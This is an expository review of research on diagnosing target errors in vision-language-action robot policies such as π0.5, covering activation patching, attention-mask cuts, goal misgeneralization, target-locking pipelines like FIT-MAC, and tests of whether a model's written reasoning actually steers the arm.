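| Only the layout differs | turns | stays | turns |

The first row is the most useful. The donor's target is the banana, but it lies on the left, where the apple lies in the original run. Copying "banana" would send the arm right, while copying "left" would leave it where it was going. To measure the turn, the researchers compared the original path o, the patched path p and the path r that the network plans when asked for the other object:

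E = (p − o) · (r − o) / |r − o|²

E is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the path all the way.

In the early layers, the image tokens represented the layout and the noun's token represented the requested object. In later layers, the text tokens represented the target's location. In π0.5, image tokens in the middle layers also represented the location, which agrees with the image route that Zhang and colleagues cut. The part of π0.5 that generates movements got most of this information from a few neighbouring layers. When Swann and colleagues let it use only layers 14 to 16 of the 18 on a real robot, it succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original.

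Patching is the nearest equivalent to moving a detector's box, but these experiments covered only 13 pairs of objects, two positions and the start of each episode. With only two positions, they couldn't distinguish a coordinate for the target from a plan to reach left.

The location in the text tokens also makes the two routes harder to separate. In π0.5, the instruction's tokens can take in the image before the action tokens draw on them, so the direct route may carry information from the image as well as remembered words, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Their direct cut could therefore have removed some correct information about the target's current place along with a remembered one. Since reaches rose, the harmful part must have outweighed the useful part in those scenes.

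*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* used a cruder substitution, replacing all the internal values that π0.5's action tokens draw on with values from another task. The arm ended nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 control trials, but it never completed either task. The replacement values came from an old image, so the arm had lost its live view of the table.

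### Does the noun matter?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, after changing their instructions. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and replaced words with synonyms or broader terms, reversed directions such as "left", named objects not in the scene, or deleted the whole instruction. They then measured how much each layer of the part that generates movement contributed to the resulting change.

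Reversed directions and missing instructions strongly affected the predicted movements, while naming an absent object had comparatively little effect in either model. This is consistent with a policy that can infer the familiar movement from the scene. However, the study compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration, so it can show that words influence the movement but not whether the network interprets them correctly. The study also used only scenes in which nothing had moved.

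The figures for π0.5 need particular caution. To save computation, Wulff and Cangelosi mostly estimated the effect of a patch from gradients, which assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. When they carried out some of the patches in full, the correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions, the estimate had the wrong sign. An investigator who used only gradient estimates on π0.5 might attribute an error to the wrong layers.

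### Compared with a module log

With the Code as Policies robot, an engineer can find the detector's wrong box in the log of a single fetch, replace it and expect the gripper to follow. With π0.5, Zhang and colleagues first had to work out which tokens could influence which others, propose two routes, write the masks and confirm that each mask removed only the connections it was meant to remove. They then needed hundreds of episodes to establish the pattern.

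The first-error rule doesn't transfer well. Like the two scores in SayCan, the routes work in parallel, here within the same layers, so neither comes first. It is also unclear what would count as a "wrong output" of the direct route, because the same influence is harmless as long as the soup stays in its usual place.

Researchers can still recover something like a log entry for the target. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examined 45 episodes in which π0.5 responded to a changed instruction by carrying out a different practised task, and compared the model's internal values with those for each of ten tasks. In 34 episodes, the closest match was the task π0.5 carried out, while comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22. Such a readout identifies the practised task that the arm will follow, but it does not show whether the network also located the object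 the user wanted.

The masks were informative partly because one of the routes in π0.5 still carried useful information. The same masks gave a mostly negative result for π0, which a separate measurement helps explain. When the researchers changed the object's name in the instruction, π0's image tokens changed less on the named objects than on the rest of the picture, while π0.5's changed more on the named objects.

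### A wrong goal, a missing ability or neither

π0.5 may have learned the goal of going wherever the named object usually stands. The training data could not have ruled this out, because "go to the soup" and "go to the soup's usual place" require the same movement in every demonstration. Shah and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization in this situation. The smooth reach to the old place is also consistent with this goal. But if this were π0.5's only goal, its occasional reaches to the moved object should be accidents, and cutting the image route should not eliminate all 29 of them.

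A second interpretation is that the network lacks a capability. It registers where the object is but cannot turn this into a reach. If so, no adjustment of the existing connections should help. π0 fits this prediction best, since the same guidance produced only six reaches in 500 episodes, although π0 seems to have trouble locating the object in the first place. For π0.5, the prediction fails with the soup, the pudding and the orange juice. Whether this satisfies Shah and colleagues' test of capability is debatable, because guidance changes how the network generates a movement, using two weights that people selected, and is neither a new prompt nor extra training.

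Retraining is a more conventional test. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and trained on matched pairs of them. On a real arm, success at unseen positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases. Varied examples can evidently teach a policy to handle unseen positions, but this doesn't establish that the original policy had that ability.

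The third reading is that π0.5 has no single goal in these scenes. One influence directs it toward the object, others direct it toward a familiar place, and the stronger side determines the movement. This reading predicts that the two cuts have opposite effects, and it allows the outcome to change with the layout. When the researchers moved LIBERO objects by less than 20 cm, π0.5 reached them in 179 of 200 episodes. It reached them in 16 of 143 episodes for moves of 20 to 30 cm, and in none of 246 for longer moves. These results alone don't establish this reading, because a policy that sees only well enough to correct its final approach would show the same decline. The effects of the cuts make the third reading the most plausible for the objects that π0.5 can locate.

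The evidence from the cuts is limited to one simulated arm and five tasks, with versions of π0 and π0.5 trained on LIBERO, so it can't explain π0.5-DROID's errors in the comparison with TiPToP. Even within LIBERO, the diagnosis varies with the object and the layout. When the chocolate pudding had moved 22 cm and the salad dressing 25 cm, π0.5 reached neither in 50 attempts each. With guidance, it reached the pudding 24 times but never the dressing, which suggests that its ability to reach the pudding was suppressed and its ability to reach the dressing was missing. Yet in a different layout, with the dressing 27 cm from its training position, π0.5 with guidance reached it in 6 of 10 episodes.

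## Policies that mark the target before they act

Researchers had to block connections inside π0.5's network to find out what guided its arm. Other systems mark the target with a box, an outline or a sentence before the arm moves, then leave most of the movement to a VLA. An engineer can read the mark, but the arm does not always have to follow it.

Li, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *FIT-MAC*, added such a step to OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 without retraining them. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark of altered tabletop tasks. The system works as follows:

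1. A planner extracts the target's name, the phrase that says where it is, and the destination.
2. The detector Grounding DINO draws boxes around candidate objects.
3. If the choice is ambiguous or the detector's confidence is low, a VLM looks at the boxes and returns the number of one of them.
4. The software stores this choice, which Li and colleagues call a target lock, and rewrites the VLA's instruction to match.
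5. A monitor watches the arm. If the arm seems to be failing, a simple programmed controller can steer the gripper to the locked object.

### The bowl beside the ramekin

In one failure, the robot had to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. Grounding DINO found the candidate bowls, but the VLM chose the one next to a ramekin, a small baking dish, and the robot grasped it. In another, the VLM chose the right bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to pick it up. The records separate the two cases:

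| Stage | Record | Wrong bowl | Failed grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | candidate boxes | bowls found | bowls found |
| Selection | number of the chosen box | wrong bowl | right bowl |
| Execution | path of the gripper | to the chosen bowl | to the chosen bowl, but no grip |

Li and colleagues attribute the wrong-bowl error to selection, and the first-error rule gives the same result. An engineer could confirm this by swapping in the number of the bowl next to the cookie box and rerunning the episode.

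The reason the VLM chose that number is harder to determine. It may have mistaken the ramekin for the cookie box, or recognised both but misjudged which bowl was next to which. In either case it had the right goal but misperceived the scene. Or the planner may have passed on the wrong phrase, which the log would show. The VLM's prompt also marks the reference object, here the cookie box, with a green box. If Grounding DINO had put the green box around the ramekin, the VLM's choice would have been correct for the image it received, and the fault would lie in detection.

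The VLM also returns a confidence and a short reason. The prompt lists the bowl's number first and the reason last, and a language model writes its output in order. If the reply follows the prompt, the model picks a bowl before it writes the reason, so the reason may be accurate but cannot have influenced the choice. An engineer would learn more by asking the same VLM to name the objects in the saved picture.

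### Instructions and coordinates

The VLA receives the chosen target only as a rewritten instruction. It also receives the camera image, so it can still go to another bowl. The recovery controller receives a position, and on each axis it computes

movement = clip((target position − gripper position) / scale, −1, 1)

Here "clip" limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. Nothing else in the formula could direct the gripper to a different object.

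A log printed by Li and colleagues contains both kinds of control. The instruction was to pick up the black bowl that was not between the plate and the ramekin, and the VLM chose the right bowl with a confidence of 0.95. Forty steps after the VLA began to move, the monitor reported that the arm was approaching the wrong target, although the lock had not changed. The recovery controller took over, and the robot completed the task. If the monitor was right, the VLA had the correct target in its instruction but moved the arm toward something else. FIT-MAC logs this as an execution failure because the lock was correct, so someone who read only the category might assume the grasp had slipped.

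Li and colleagues also removed the recovery controller and repeated the tests. The table gives success rates for changed instructions in two LIBERO suites. Tasks in the object suite differ in which object the robot should put in a basket, and tasks in the spatial suite differ in which of two identical bowls it should take.

| VLA and suite | VLA alone | Lock and rewritten instruction | With recovery controller |
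|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, object | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| π0.5, object | 1% | 8% | 80% |
| OpenVLA, spatial | 0% | 28% | 38% |
| π0.5, spatial | 1% | 47% | 25% |

In the object suite, the rewritten instruction hardly helped, while a controller that had to use the coordinates usually succeeded. In the spatial suite, the rewritten instruction helped π0.5 a great deal, but FIT-MAC may also change how often the VLA receives new images, so the wording may not account for the whole gain. The recovery controller made π0.5 worse in that suite, with a drop from 47% to 25%. A controller can act on the locked target and still fail, either because the lock is on the wrong bowl or because the programmed grasp is poor.

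### Hiding the other objects

Another way to make a VLA depend on the chosen target is to remove everything else from its images. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a real arm that puts groceries in a bin. One network outlines every object, and the software writes a number on each. A VLM picks the numbers of the objects that matter in the main camera's image, then uses cropped pictures of them to find the same objects in the wrist camera's image. The software blanks out everything else, including the Coke if the VLM picked the Pepsi, and replaces the remaining pixels with estimated depth. The VLA, a retrained π0 or π0-FAST, receives these images with the instruction and the arm's joint angles.

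With seven other objects on the table, the version with π0 succeeded in 79% of trials, while ordinary VLAs fell below 10%. The comparison puts the ordinary VLAs at a disadvantage, because all the training demonstrations had a single object. The *APT* bound implies that a policy can match such demonstrations without using the noun.

Vo and colleagues also put one object on the table and asked for a different one. The systems with hidden objects correctly left it alone in about 95% of trials, compared with at most about 40% for π0.5 and 10% to 15% for the other VLAs.

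In their example of a perception failure, a mustard bottle was partly hidden behind a mayonnaise bottle, and the region passed to the VLA for the main camera's image included both. The gripper then collided with the mustard instead of grasping it. Because the robot had gone to the right object, someone reviewing the video would probably record a bad grasp, but the masked image shows both bottles in one region. If the outlining network had merged them, as Vo and colleagues say it can in dense clutter, there was no number for the VLM to choose for the mustard alone. In FIT-MAC's case, by contrast, a correct choice was available.

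The wrist camera's image did isolate the mustard, so the log contains one good mark and one bad mark for the same target. π0 combines them internally and has no explicit way to rely on the better view. The two views' marks can also fall on different objects. When Vo and colleagues had the VLM choose the target separately in each image, success on instructions such as "place the left object in the bin" fell from 73% to 43%.

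### Targets in words

Some VLAs generate a text plan before they act. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues introduced this method, embodied chain-of-thought, in 2024, training a policy to reason in text before each movement, partly so that people could inspect and correct the plan. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting the text based on human feedback raised that policy's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists π0.5 among the models that can generate a plan, such as "pick up the soup can", before they act.

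In such a model, the written target is one input among several:

```
The arm must use the target:
image + instruction → marked target → motion

The arm can ignore the target:
image + instruction → written target → motion
image + instruction → motion
```

A correct sentence can therefore accompany a correct movement without affecting it. To test whether the sentence affects the movement, researchers have to change only the sentence.

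Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short text before every ten movements. When the task is to turn on the stove, the text places the stove at "right-middle" and says to turn its knob. They used LIBERO's goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene. A program replaced object names, for example changing "stove" to "cream cheese box", in the instruction, the model's text or both. They ran 600 episodes for each combination.

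| | Text names the right objects | Text names the wrong objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Wrong instruction | 59.3% | 11.5% |

When the model wrote its own text from the wrong instruction, it succeeded 11.5% of the time. Success rose to 59.3% when the researchers instead inserted the text it would have written for the right instruction. The increase appeared in all ten tasks and ranged from 10 to 87 percentage points, so the motion clearly depended on the text. The motion also depended on the instruction, because even with the right text, a wrong instruction lowered success by 38 points. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a drop of only 5 to 15. The inserted text contained some duplicated formatting markers, which may have affected the size of these differences.

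In 76.5% of those episodes, the robot completed the right task while its text named the wrong objects, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the log. The robot may have succeeded because the program changed only the names. Text that places a "cream cheese box" at the right-middle and says to turn its knob still describes the stove fairly well. Text that also gave the wrong position might cause more failures.

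The success score did not show where the arm went when the robot failed. Trinh and colleagues looked at five recorded episodes of one task with altered text. The robot succeeded in three, and in the other two it acted on the object named in the altered text.

In the other three LIBERO suites, changing the text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern for π0.5 when the noun in the instruction changes, with the largest effect in the goal suite. So a written target may guide the arm in one scene but have almost no influence in another where the image is enough.

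How closely a model follows its text rather than the instruction also varies between models. *TRAP*, a 2026 paper cited by Trinh and colleagues, paired a model's text with an instruction for a different task. The VLA GraspVLA completed the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

### When the text is right and the arm is wrong

Wu and colleagues trained π0 to write a plan, a list of completed steps, and the next step. On tasks from its training, the text was always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not follow it. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

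This is good evidence that the network could identify the requested object, but it doesn't show why the arm took the cream cheese. The part that produces movement may have confused the two objects, or it may have gone to a familiar place, as π0.5 did when its target had moved.

Wu and colleagues added an outside check that the robot's movements match its written plan. The model proposes ten sequences of movements, and a simulator predicts the result of each. Another model, GPT-4o, compares the results with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This improved performance by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar tasks. The check can only choose among the proposed sequences, and it would enforce the plan even if the plan named the wrong object. GPT-4o could also introduce a referent error by confusing the soup with the cream cheese.

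Another way to test whether a policy uses its text is to interrupt it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forces the model to act after only the first i reasoning steps and compares that movement, Aᵢ, with the movement A that follows the complete text:

dependence on the remaining steps = |A − Aᵢ|

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two movements. The difference was notably small when the model had written nothing, so on average its movement was already nearly the same before it began to reason. The paper's likely explanation is that the model started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing.

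For referent errors, this measure is less direct than swapping names. In a familiar task, the instruction alone may lead to the same movement as the text, so a small difference doesn't prove that text naming another object would have no effect. A large difference might mean only that the arm moved faster. *Fast ECoT* also tested a version that writes and moves at the same time. Its movements generally depended less on the text, probably because the text lagged behind. With such a robot, an engineer has to check which moment a logged sentence describes.

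In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that even text that matches the movement can hide the real cause of an action if its steps don't describe the scene or don't follow from one another. They trained a critic to score both qualities and rewarded a policy for high scores. On a synthetic test set, the policy was 1.6 times as responsive to rare altered situations as a leading policy. But because the critic scores the text, a policy could still score well with accurate, coherent text that has no effect on the arm.

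### Testing a written target

Suppose a user asks for a Coke, and a VLA of this kind writes a sentence and then takes the Pepsi. An engineer can restore the starting scene, change the sentence and run the robot again:

| Original text | Edited text | Where the arm now goes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the Pepsi" | "pick up the Coke" | Coke | the text carried the error to the arm |
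| "pick up the Pepsi" | "pick up the Coke" | Pepsi | the text reported the target but did not select it |
| "pick up the Coke" | "pick up the apple" | apple | the text guides the arm, and the network links "Coke" to the Pepsi |
| "pick up the Coke" | "pick up the apple" | Pepsi | something other than the text selected the target |

The second and fourth explanations are less certain, because the instruction still says "Coke" and DeepThinkVLA responded to both texts. The network might also link the word "Coke" to the Pepsi, in which case no edit containing that word would help. The engineer should therefore change the instruction as well in some runs. It also helps to reinsert the original sentence unchanged, to check that the insertion itself doesn't disturb the robot. Trinh and colleagues checked this for a single movement and list a test over whole episodes as a control still to be done.

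If the error did pass through the text, the name "Pepsi" alone doesn't show whether the model misread the request or failed to recognise the Coke. A box, a point or even a rough position is more useful. For example, the Pepsi may be on the right when the text reads "the Coke is on the right". If the arm switches cans when the engineer changes "right" to "left", the robot had the correct goal but misperceived its target.
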